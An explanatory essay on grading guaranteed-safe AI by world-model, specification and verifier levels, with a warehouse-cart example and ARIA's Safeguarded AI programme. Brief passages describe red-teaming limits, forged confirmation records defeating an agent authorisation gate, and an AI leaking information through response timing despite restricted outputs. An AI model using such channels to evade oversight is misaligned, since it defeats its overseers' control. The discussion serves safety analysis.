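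NASA-STD-7009, which NASA issued in 2008 after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, grades the credibility of simulations. Its original scale scored eight factors from 0 to 4: verification, validation, the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results, their robustness, the model's history of use, the management of the modelling work, and the qualifications of the people doing it. The overall score was the lowest of the eight.

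A profile like this would distinguish between world models that share a W level. For example, two W3 models of the cart may both have passed a full expert audit, but one uses slip rates from this warehouse and the other uses rates from a different building with a cleaner floor. The second would score lower on input data, so a reader could tell what to measure next.

The verifier scale also has a forerunner in John Rushby's 1993 report *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, which distinguished four levels of rigour in the use of mathematical methods. At level 0, engineers use none. At level 1, they use mathematical concepts and notation in otherwise ordinary documents. Level 2 adds formal specification languages with some software support. At level 3, the language is fully formal and a computer proves theorems or checks proofs. Rushby treated the extent of use separately.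 Engineers can apply any level to the whole system or to one component, and to all its important properties or just a few. The V scale does not grade extent, although the specification covers part of it.

Aviation grades software by the amount of work required. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives at the top level of DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, and 69, 62 and 26 at the three levels below. Someone independent has to confirm the result for 33 of the 71 objectives at the top level, but for only 5 of the 26 at the lowest. Rushby objects that these counts don't show how much assurance is lost at the lower levels. Nobody can say whether dropping from 62 objectives to 26 makes a dangerous fault twice or a hundred times as likely.

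### Do separately written programs fail separately?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates the value of independence with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*, and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². The paper suggests applying this reasoning to a self-driving car with several types of sensor, and to a group of AI models that look for malicious inputs.

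The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities separately write a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

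Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 different models, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. This comparison understates the excess, because one very bad program accounts for much of the expected overlap. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 shared failures, compared with 2.7 expected.

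Most of the shared failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially when the points lie almost in a line. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were in different languages and had both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

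Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, which reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, about a threefold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average would have been about 0.3, more than a thousandfold improvement.

Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. This is limited evidence for voting, because 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, and 10,296 of the 11,844 groups included at least two of these programs, which guaranteed a correct majority. The clearest benefit of voting was protection against a bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed only 419 times.

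Failures can be correlated even when the programs share no code and no mistakes, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of the people in the warehouse wear dark jackets. Two detectors each miss 9% of those people and about 0.01% of everyone else, so each misses one person in 1,000 overall. Suppose also that within each group their misses are completely independent. The chance that both miss a given person is then

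0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.000081

That is 81 in a million, whereas the 1/*n*² rule gives one in a million. To find the error, the engineers would have to think of testing dark jackets separately. Different kinds of sensor may help more than different programs, since a laser scanner and a camera are less likely to miss the same people.

### Computing confidence in a safety argument

Some researchers have tried to replace grades by calculating confidence in the whole safety argument from confidence in each piece of evidence. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks, which link claims by conditional probabilities. Six kept disbelief separate from lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages.

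The developers of these techniques had mostly supported them with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then varied them to look for implausible answers, which they found for nine of the twelve techniques. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether a critical system is safe enough to use, and warned that their apparent mathematical rigour might lead people to trust bad results.

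One of the twelve gives an example in which confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. With equal weights, a perfect proof of a worthless specification would score 50%. Averaging a system's W, S and V levels would have the same flaw. The four-term sum avoids it because improving one term doesn't reduce a large doubt in another.

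The *Confidence Measures* slides from SRI, the research institute where Rushby worked on these methods, recommend such calculations for finding the weak parts of an argument and for comparing arguments at different grades, but not for making the final decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to combine confidence from a rigorous development process with confidence from testing. Suppose the process leaves engineers 95% sure that a system has no faults, and the system then runs for *n* hours without failing. They can expect it to run for about another 10*n* hours without failing. If they knew only the test record, they would estimate about an even chance of a failure in the next *n* hours.

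However, most of that benefit comes from the initial 95% confidence. Even with no testing, the chance of a failure would be at most 5%. If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, *n* hours without a failure reduce the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 10*n* hours only to about 3.6%. The method therefore works for aircraft software, where decades of experience support the initial confidence, but there is no comparable reason to start at 95% for a neural network that nobody understands in detail.

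### What carries over to the AI scales

The W, S and V levels describe the assurance a system has, while an ASIL or a SIL specifies the assurance it needs, given how much harm it could do. The requirement is the more useful starting point for a regulator. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions a possible counterpart, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which classify AI systems by how dangerous they could be. But a danger level can't be compared directly with a W, S and V triple, so a common measure is needed to connect them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest rough failure rates for this purpose: one in a thousand for weak assurance, one in a million for modest, one in a billion for strong, and one in a trillion for risks to humanity's existence. They call these figures speculative, and the last is far beyond anything engineers have demonstrated for a complex system.

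The car standard's rule for combining levels doesn't carry over to a single W, S or V scale. ASILs A to D all measure the rigour of development, so it makes some sense to replace one D with two Bs, whereas W1 and W3 are different kinds of model. If two learned simulators agree that the cart is safe, that is better evidence than one simulator gives, especially if different teams trained them on different footage. But no expert has audited either, so the pair is still W1.

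Engineers also cannot use decomposition to make up for a weak part of a triple with a stronger one. Decomposition applies to two components that could each prevent the harm alone, so an accident requires both to fail. In a triple, a weakness in any one part is enough to undermine the claim.

Decomposition does fit a system with two complete triples, such as the self-driving car with an emergency backup. Each triple supports a separate argument that the car won't hit anyone, and the backup can be given the higher grade because it is simpler. The standards would require the two arguments to be independent. They aren't independent if both world models leave out the same wall or if the same AI wrote both specifications, and the experiment by Ron and colleagues suggests that using a different AI for each may not be enough. For the cart, the engineers would want the backup to have its own sensor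 and model of braking, and a rule written by people who hadn't seen the first rule.

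## How can proposals and partial systems be compared by level?

Three figures in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one for each scale, place existing research programmes at different levels. Green marks approaches that count as guaranteed safe, yellow marks borderline ones, and red marks the rest. The programmes include:

- **Cautious scientist AI**, from the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The system would weigh many theories of the world by how well they fit the evidence, and reject actions that plausible theories predict to be harmful.
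- **Provably beneficial AI**, from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The system would stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from their behaviour.
- **Provably safe systems**, from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Software and hardware would run only with machine-checked proofs of safety.
- **Verified AI**, from the Berkeley computer scientist Sanjit Seshia, which extends the formal methods used for chips and programs to systems with learned components.
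- Proposals by Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, for an AI that plans with a learned world model under fixed safety constraints, and by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an AI that reasons explicitly about the ethics of its options before it acts.

The figures also cover ordinary training and testing methods.

Like the levels, the colours describe what an approach would provide if it worked. A green programme may not have produced a working system, while millions of people use products built with red methods.

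In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, the paper's co-author Nora Ammann describes three kinds of world model that people could check. One is learned from data but has to agree with accepted science, another consists of parts that different experts audit, and a third is a sound abstraction of physics, which she associates with Tegmark and Omohundro. These correspond to W2, W3 and W4 respectively.

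Because every scale starts at zero, the levels can also describe systems that lack some of the parts. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) discusses two common safety checks that have no world model. In an evaluation, a developer puts a fixed set of questions to a model, judges a sample of the answers, and releases the model if the share of unsafe answers is small enough. In red-teaming, skilled testers try to provoke unsafe answers, and the developer releases the model if they fail. If humans judge the answers, the evaluation is at (W0, S1, V2) and red-teaming is at (W0, S1, V1). Dalrymple objects that users can also write programs that call a model many times in complicated ways, which vastly increases the number of situations that neither check covers. A longer list of questions would leave the evaluation at the same levels, but adding a world model would raise its W level and let testers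 count harmful outcomes instead of unsafe answers.

The level can also depend on the claim. The proof in *Containment Verification* is at W5 for the claim that an AI agent emits only permitted actions, because the proof needs no facts about the outside world. The same system is at W0 for the claim that the agent never harms anyone, because it has no description of what the permitted actions lead to.

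### Three designs for the cart

Suppose the warehouse has to choose between three designs:

| Design | World model | Specification | Verifier | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A program that experts have audited | The cart never enters the walking area | A certificate that gives a sound upper bound | (W3, S3, V9) |
| B | The same program, extended to include people and the cart's laser scanner | The area rule, plus a rule against moving while touching anything that a neural network classifies as a person | A search that starts where failures seem most likely | (W3, S4, V7) |
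| C | A neural network trained on the cart's logs | The area rule | A proof about the driving software and the network together | (W1, S3, V9) |

(B stays at W3 because a laser scanner follows simple geometry that experts can audit. A camera would probably need a learned simulator.)

Adding up the levels gives a meaningless total, because the result depends on how many levels the paper defines. A totals 15, B 14 and C 13, but if the paper had defined two more levels between S3 and S4, B's specification would be S6 and its total would be 16. B would then rank above A, although neither cart had changed. Averages have the same flaw. Taking the lowest of the three numbers, as NASA does with its scores for simulations, doesn't work either, because there is no basis for treating W3 as equivalent to V3.

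One triple ranks above another if it is no lower on any scale and higher on at least one. A ranks above C because its world model level is higher and its other two levels are the same. B can't be ranked against either, because it has the highest specification level and the lowest verifier level.

Most comparisons end without a ranking. The scales have 6, 8 and 11 levels, which gives 6 × 8 × 11 = 528 possible triples and 139,128 pairs of different triples. One triple ranks above the other in 49,368 of those pairs, or about 35%. Design A ranks above 159 triples and below 29, and can't be ranked against the other 339. Some of the 528 triples don't describe a coherent claim, and some of the rankings are questionable because W5 and V10 may not belong at the top of their scales.

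To choose between A and B, the engineers need numbers. Here are some invented ones for the chance of an injury per shift, leaving out the tiny chance of a verifier error:

| Term | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Permitted violations | 0.000004 | *p* |
| Uncovered harm | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.0101 | 0.002 + *p* |

B has a higher model error because its model has to include people, and less uncovered harm because its rules protect people on both sides of the line. The value of *p* is unknown because a V7 search doesn't bound it, but B supports the stronger claim as long as *p* is below about 0.008. By the 3/*n* rule, the engineers can be 95% confident that it is if they independently draw 375 simulated shifts, using the highest chance of slipping that the model allows, and the cart breaks neither rule in any of them.

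This extra test raises B to V8, so the triples still can't be ranked. But the engineers now have a good reason to prefer B.

### What a triple leaves out

A system can beat another on all three scales and still be useless. Suppose a cart's software never sends a drive command. "Never send a drive command" is a narrow formal rule, so it is S3. The software obeys it in every possible world, which is W5, and anyone can read the one-line proof, which is V10. The parked cart's triple, (W5, S3, V10), beats design A's.

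Dalrymple guards against such useless guarantees by requiring a demonstration in which a certified controller outperforms uncertified ones and copes better with adverse events.

The period that a claim covers matters just as much. A cart that starts ten cells away can't reach the walking area in nine moves, so a V9 proof can correctly put its risk over the next nine moves at zero. A V9 proof that the risk is at most one in a million, however long the cart runs, is worth far more, even though its bound is higher. Two V9 proofs about the same period can also give very different bounds, as the cart's certificates did.

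Whether a bound is good enough depends on the limit the warehouse has set. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann treats choosing this limit as separate from choosing the specification, and wants society to make both choices openly instead of leaving them to one research team.

Finally, two models can both be W3 even if one covers only swept floors and the other covers any floor where the chance of slipping is at most 0.3. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls the set of conditions in which a guarantee holds its *operational design domain*, a term from the regulation of self-driving cars. Developers should declare this domain in advance, in a form that can be checked before anyone relies on the guarantee. "The floor was swept this morning and the load is under 200 kilograms" meets this requirement, but "all conditions in which the cart is safe" is circular. Yin also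 proposes testing whether a declaration is honest by checking that the guarantee fails for difficult cases just outside the domain. This test seems too strict for safety work, where a careful engineer might declare a smaller domain than the proof supports.

### A reporting template

A short form can record all of this next to the levels. Here it is for design A, again with invented details:

| Entry | Design A |
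|---|---|
| Claim | The cart stays out of the walking area |
| World model | W3: two warehouse engineers audited every line |
| Specification | S3: one formula in temporal logic |
| Verifier | V9: the certificate (1/4)ˣ |
| Status | Built and verified, not yet in use |
| Conditions | Swept floor, where the chance of moving nearer is at most 0.2; load under 200 kilograms; start ten cells away, give or take one |
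| Period | One eight-hour shift |
| Proven bound | 4 in a million per shift |
| Limit | 10 in a million per shift, chosen by the safety committee |
| Doubt about the world model | 100 in a million per shift, in the auditors' judgement |
| Not covered | People who step over the line, falling loads, fires |
| Useful work | 40 deliveries a shift, compared with 44 for an uncertified cart |
| Monitoring | The cart stops after five moves nearer in a row |

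The proven bound is well within the limit, but the doubt about the world model is 25 times the bound and ten times the limit. A safety inspector who saw only (W3, S3, V9) and the bound would probably approve the cart, but an inspector who saw the whole form would ask for better evidence about the floor.

The form includes a status entry because research programmes report the levels they hope to reach. A proposal could use the same form to list targets instead of results, without readers mistaking a planned W4 model for an existing one.

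### Scope and scale

Dalrymple wrote *Safeguarded AI* as the thesis for a research programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Ammann's new thesis for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and dated May 2026, describes progress along two axes instead of using the W, S and V levels.

*Scope* is the range of systems that people can model and verify. It widens from discrete states to continuous ones, from known probabilities to sets of probabilities, and from software alone to systems that also depend on electronics, physical motion and learned components. *Scale* is how close verified work gets to deployment. It runs from toy examples and isolated lemmas, through components and subsystems, to whole maintained systems that survive changes, integration with other systems and attacks.

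The cart's certificate and the proof of seL4, a small operating-system core, are both V9, but they differ widely on these axes. The certificate has the wider scope because it covers physical movement and a range of probabilities. But it is a toy example, whereas seL4 withstood long attempts by professional attackers to break into real systems that used it, including a manned helicopter.

These axes are useful to a funder who wants to know what verification can already do, but less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular system. Thousands of companies may maintain and use a verified program whose rule leaves out the most serious danger, and neither scope nor scale would reveal that.

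### Other gradings

Several other gradings appeared in 2026, and most of them measure something that the W, S and V levels don't.

Yin grades methods of checking the output of language models from L0 to L5, according to where the standard for the check comes from and what passing it guarantees. At L0, the only assurance comes from the model itself. L1 uses fixed rules taken from the problem, and L2 uses an independent source of truth, such as a known answer. L3 also guarantees that nothing is missing for one property, and L4 does so for a whole class of properties. L5 would do so for every property, which is impossible.

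A maths problem from Yin's experiments illustrates the difference between L2 and L3. The correct answers were 0 and 2, but the AI proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem, an L2 check, confirmed that 2 was correct but couldn't reveal the missing 0. Solving for the complete set of answers, an L3 check, would reveal it.

Yin holds that claims about the open world can't exceed L2, because no formal system contains all the relevant facts. On that view, the cart's certificate is L3 for the cart in the model, but the claim about the real warehouse is L2 at best. The triple (W3, S3, V9) describes both claims, so the difference is easy to overlook.

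A high level doesn't make a system accurate. In one of Yin's own tests, an AI system with a checker that included L3 methods got 16, 15 and 13 of 20 maths problems right in three runs. The same language model without the checker got all 20 right every time. The system with the checker did worse mainly because the model often made mistakes when it split a problem into parts for the checker.

*The Same Zero* (2026) applies Yin's levels to attacks on AI agents and argues that two systems with the same measured attack rate may have very different guarantees. In an example Yin describes, a gate that checked whether an agent's actions were authorised blocked every unauthorised action in its tests, but when 10% of the confirmation records were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

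*Containment Verification* orders guarantees by the situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers only the tested inputs, a distributional one covers a stated distribution of inputs, and a universal one covers every action the AI could request. The paper puts red-teaming at the empirical level and training on human feedback at the distributional level, if the training's assumptions hold. The V scale reverses that order, because training without testing is V0 and red-teaming is at least V1. The V scale seems right here, since a developer who has trained a model carefully but never tested it has very little evidence about how it behaves.

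None of these gradings deals with dishonest developers. A company could publish a flawless V9 proof about one network and deploy another. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company deserves:

| Level | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
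| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
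| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, so a V9 proof from an AI company would need at least an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

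Two surveys suggest further entries for the reporting form. *Towards Safe World Models* separates evidence that a model's predictions are correct from evidence about what happens when a planner uses them, because neither implies the other. For the cart, the first would be a record of accurate slip predictions, and the second a record of the routes the planner chose. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 38 studies partly by when verification happens relative to the agent's actions. The V scale does not record timing, although a proof before deployment and a check before every move protect people in different ways.

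### Who uses the levels?

Few people besides the paper's authors seem to have adopted the W, S and V levels. Among the authors, Dalrymple used them to say that ARIA's verification work would cover V7 to V9, and Ammann used them in her reply to critics. *Containment Verification* cites the paper but has its own ordering.

One possible obstacle is that nobody has shown that two people would give the same system the same triple. Yin tested agreement on the L levels by having four separate runs of a language model each classify about 50 methods, using only the rules and the evidence. Agreement between pairs of runs was 0.77 to 0.84, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between a run and Yin's own classifications was much lower, at 0.43 to 0.55, and Yin acknowledges that no human raters have tried the classification yet.

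The same experiment with the W, S and V levels would require few resources. Raters would probably disagree about whether a simple formula that an AI wrote and an engineer audited is S3 or S5, whether a sampler is V6 or V7, and whether a proof about software alone is W0 or W5. Each disagreement would reveal a definition that needs rewriting before a regulator could rely on it.

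## Which combinations of levels are within reach?

The 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the clearest attempt to use the levels as targets. Dalrymple wanted AI systems that would help scientists and engineers build world models at W2 to W4, for example by extracting measurements from engineering drawings or equations from scientific papers. Other systems would reason about those models at V6 and would have to give mutually consistent answers to questions such as how likely the cart is to slip on a dusty floor. Further systems would check plans against a safety specification at V7 to V9.

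### Is V7 a guarantee?

Dalrymple counted V7 to V9 as guaranteed safe methods. But according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, strong guarantees need a verifier at V8 or above. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because the paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system includes asymptotic guarantees, and only the word "strong" excludes them. Read literally, though, the definition also includes V6.

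The first version of the thesis covered only sound bounds. Dalrymple later widened it to include estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided that the method also searches for the worst case. For the cart, the method would search for the most dangerous chance of slipping that the model allows. Suppose the model allows the chance of moving away from the walking area to be anything from 0.75 to 0.85, and the search has so far only got down to 0.78. The estimated risk is then about three in a million, well within the warehouse's limit of ten in a million, but the true worst case is 17 in a million. In a model of a power grid with thousands of unknowns, the engineers couldn't tell how far the search still had to go.

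Dalrymple also hoped to attach a kind of certificate to estimates from random sampling. It would record every step of the sampler and show that its random numbers came from a public source. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had picked a lucky run, but not that the run was long enough, which is the main worry at V7. A V7 search is well worth doing, but calling its result a guarantee encourages people to rely on a number that may be far too low, so V8 seems the better minimum level for a guarantee.

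### What happened to the targets

ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop this machine learning, and offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. It cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities that the winning team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have turned down every applicant.

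The money went instead to the programme's tools: languages for writing models, databases for storing proofs, and interfaces for reviewing what AI agents have produced. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann, who has since taken over the programme, gives a second reason for the change. The original hope was that governments and companies would agree to run powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a specification. Dalrymple had used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that rivals could rationally agree to this if the research took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. By 2026 Ammann considered a timely international agreement less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

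ARIA also changed the applications it would pay for. It had planned to spend £5.4 million on about ten teams studying uses such as energy networks and clinical trials, and then £8.4 million on a second phase. It dropped the second phase, and in May 2026 it called for proposals in cybersecurity, offering £20 million. By October, ARIA was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

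The levels disappeared because Dalrymple had attached them to the part of the programme that ARIA cancelled. But applicants to the cybersecurity call must provide much the same information under other names. They must describe the attacker and the remaining assumptions (a world model), state a precise security property (a specification) and produce evidence that a machine can check (a verifier).

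One of the call's example targets is the "control plane" that companies often add to WireGuard, which is software for encrypted connections between computers. The control plane decides which devices may connect to which. ARIA would like a proof that only authorised devices can find and reach each other, and that this remains true as people enrol devices, change keys and withdraw access. The proof would have to hold even if an attacker tampers with messages or takes over one legitimate device. It would assume that WireGuard's own encryption works and that whoever issues the identities does so correctly. A successful result would be (W3, S3, V9).

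The programme ends in late 2027, and until then the cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, an independent red team attacks the result for a week, and everybody spends the last week reviewing the attack and choosing a harder target. A valid proof should leave the red team nothing to find inside the model, so its attacks mostly test the specification and the assumptions.

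### Five cases

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes eight examples of problems that the approach might solve, from translating code to stabilising the climate. Most are proposals, and they vary a lot in precision. The specification for a medical AI begins with "Precisely diagnose diseases", which no verifier could use as it stands. Each example lists a specification, a world model and an AI system, but no verifier.

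The triples below are judgements based on the paper's definitions, not published grades. Another reader could reasonably grade several of them a level higher or lower.

| Case | Property proved or wanted | Size or cost | Triple now | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seL4 operating-system core | The code behaves as its specification describes | 9,300 lines; 27 person-years | (W3, S3, V9) | The same levels for larger programs |
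| A small drone controller | The drone is stable | 275 parameters | (W1, S3, V9) | (W3, S3, V9) |
| An AI planner for medicine supplies | Hospitals don't run out of a drug | £5.4 million planned for about ten application teams | (W3, S0, V0) | (W3, S3, V8) |
| A DNA synthesiser that screens orders | It makes nothing dangerous | A proposal | (W0, S3, V2) | (W3, S3, V9), but only for "makes nothing outside an approved list" |
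| A general language-model assistant | It never gives harmful advice | Billions of parameters | (W0, S2, V4) | Much the same |

**Verified software** is the strongest case. The seL4 proof is V9, and its specification is a hand-written formal description of what the code should do. Its world model is a description, written and reviewed by experts, of how the processor runs the code. The size and effort figures for seL4 in ARIA's call for proposals work out to one person-year for every 344 lines. The call also mentions CompCert, a compiler proved to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. It took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

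Code translation could reach the same levels, with the advantage that the old program supplies most of the specification. A Rust translation of a C program, for example, should do what the C program did. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* cites successful proofs for simple programs, which only calculate a result and don't change anything else. The paper's specification also requires the translated code to be free of certain security holes. That can conflict with the first requirement, because an exact translation may preserve a hole in the old program. Somebody then has to decide which of the old program's behaviours were intended.

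Until recently, the price put all this out of reach for most software. Ammann mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, verifying 16,000 lines would take about 46 person-years. (An operating-system core is harder to verify than most programs, so this is probably an overestimate, but not by enough to close the gap.)

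**Vehicles with neural networks** come next. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the winning tool settled every stability question about a drone controller joined to a learned model of the drone's motion. The proof is V9, but the world model is only W1 because it is learned. Engineers know the physics of small drones well, so they could raise the world model to W3 by replacing the learned model with audited equations and a realistic margin of error.

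A complete self-driving car is much further off. It has to recognise pedestrians, so its specification needs a learned definition of a person (S4) and its world model needs a learned simulator of what the cameras see (W1). V7 is probably the highest verifier level achievable for the whole car. The emergency backup could reach a higher level, since a rule such as "stop before hitting anything" needs only a model of the brakes and a reliable distance sensor.

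The seL4 proof covered only the software's behaviour, not whether the helicopter running it would stay in the air, so that helicopter is not a precedent here.

**Supply chains and power grids** are the kind of application Safeguarded AI was originally meant to demonstrate. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand, where small errors in the starting conditions don't ruin the forecast, and where operators have an existing method to compare with. Each problem also had to come in sizes ranging from nearly trivial to beyond anyone's current ability. In effect, these criteria select problems for which W3 is attainable.

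SAILS, the project that ARIA features from this group, deals with medicine supplies. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of supply processes. If those people have checked the models thoroughly, the models are W3. ARIA's description mentions industrial partners but no formal safety rule or verified planner, so the table has S0 and V0. Both levels could rise quickly, because a rule about running out of a drug is easy to write and a computer can simulate the 69,000 independent cases that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of one percentage point.

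Reaching V9 for a large network is harder. Ammann warns that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and suggests training a second network as a certificate. One of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's list works on *supermartingale* certificates, which are functions that never rise on average. The cart's function (1/4)ˣ is a simple example.

A **DNA synthesis** machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, as Omohundro described, needs a proof about its software and an audited model of its chemistry, which is an ordinary engineering problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a more demanding example, in which the AI should reject any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxic substance, and accept useful ones. That requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

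Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, points out that much of that model is missing. Biologists can't yet identify about 40% of the RNA in the human body, and predicting what an unfamiliar molecule does may require quantum chemistry. A list of forbidden sequences doesn't solve the problem either. A proof that the machine never makes a listed sequence is V9, but if the rule requires an exact match, changing one letter of the sequence gets around it.

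Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches a cautious alternative. Researchers would flag every DNA fragment that might help something enter human cells, then try to design an antibody against each one. Machines would not make fragments for which nobody could find an antibody, and hospitals could produce the successful antibodies on demand. Ammann accepts that this is too hard for now. It would also need W3 models of a huge number of protein interactions, so it belongs at the far end of the scales.

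**A general assistant** is the weakest case, even though it is the kind of AI most people use. A typical developer writes principles in ordinary language, has another AI judge whether the assistant follows them, and uses automated tools to look for failures. This combination is (W0, S2, V4). According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a robust definition of "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out badly can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it. The developer could instead require that the assistant never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

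Ammann's post describes a very restricted assistant that may answer a question only if it can prove that its answer is the only correct one. If someone asks for the smallest prime number above a million, the AI can reply "1,000,003" or decline. Because it has only these two options, it can't hide a message in its choice of words, and each reply carries at most one bit of influence.

A commenter tried to turn this into a safety claim about people by assuming that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than some number of bits, and limiting people's use of the AI to stay below that number. The commenter also noted that nobody knows the right number, and that the AI could pass extra information by answering some questions faster than others. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work such an assistant could do. Most requests people make of chatbots, such as drafting a letter,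 have no single correct answer, so the restricted assistant would have to decline them.

### What AI proof-writing has changed

Verification used to take a lot of work, mainly because people had to write the proofs. The *vericoding* benchmark, which ARIA's call for proposals cites, measured how much of this work language models could do in 2025. Researchers gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs, with proofs that each program met its specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference is that Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, while Lean leaves more of them to the proof's author. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark reports that the success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year.

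Current models can do far more. OpenAI has released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the disproof passed Lean's checker. The conjecture held that any two corners of a flat-sided shape in many dimensions are connected by a fairly short path of edges. Sophie Huiberts counts it as one of the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). An AI that can find and formalise an argument like this can probably handle most of the proofs that make ordinary software expensive to verify.

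ARIA's budget gives an idea of how much less work it expects proofs to take. A typical cybersecurity team has two to four people, £2.5 million to £3.5 million for 10 to 15 months, and up to £200,000 of computing for each cycle. If four people verified something the size of seL4 in the six building weeks of one cycle, that would take less than half a person-year, almost 60 times less than the original verification took. ARIA doesn't require this, and the first targets will be smaller, but it expects targets to grow as AI improves.

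All of these successes concern V. In the vericoding test, people supplied the specifications. Mathematicians had stated the Hirsch conjecture long before any AI worked on it, and it concerns purely mathematical shapes, so no one had to model the physical world. Someone still had to check that the Lean statement matched the conjecture, but that is a small job compared with defining "harm".

Proof-writing also improves faster because a proof checker gives an AI immediate and exact feedback. In its 2025 interview, ARIA notes that this feedback is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. An AI can attempt a million proofs overnight and learn from each. No program can give it comparable feedback on whether a rule expresses what people meant, or whether a model matches a real floor. An AI could find the cart's certificate in seconds, but it wouldn't discover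 the wall at the far end of the warehouse by studying that certificate.

Faster proofs therefore shorten only part of the work. Suppose the warehouse needs ten weeks to measure the floor and audit the model, five weeks to agree on the rules, and 25 weeks to write the proof. If AI writes the proof 25 times faster, the total falls from 40 weeks to 16. Making the proof instantaneous would save only one more week.

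Even for software, the world model can be an obstacle to higher assurance. The official description of how a processor behaves is often a prose document hundreds of pages long, as ARIA's call for proposals explains, and its ambiguities emerge when two manufacturers interpret it differently. Nobody can prove much about how a program behaves on a chip until someone turns that document into mathematics. For climate science and epidemiology, Ammann suggests the goal may have to shift from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent. That would be useful, but a consistent model can still be wrong, so consistency alone wouldn't raise its W level.

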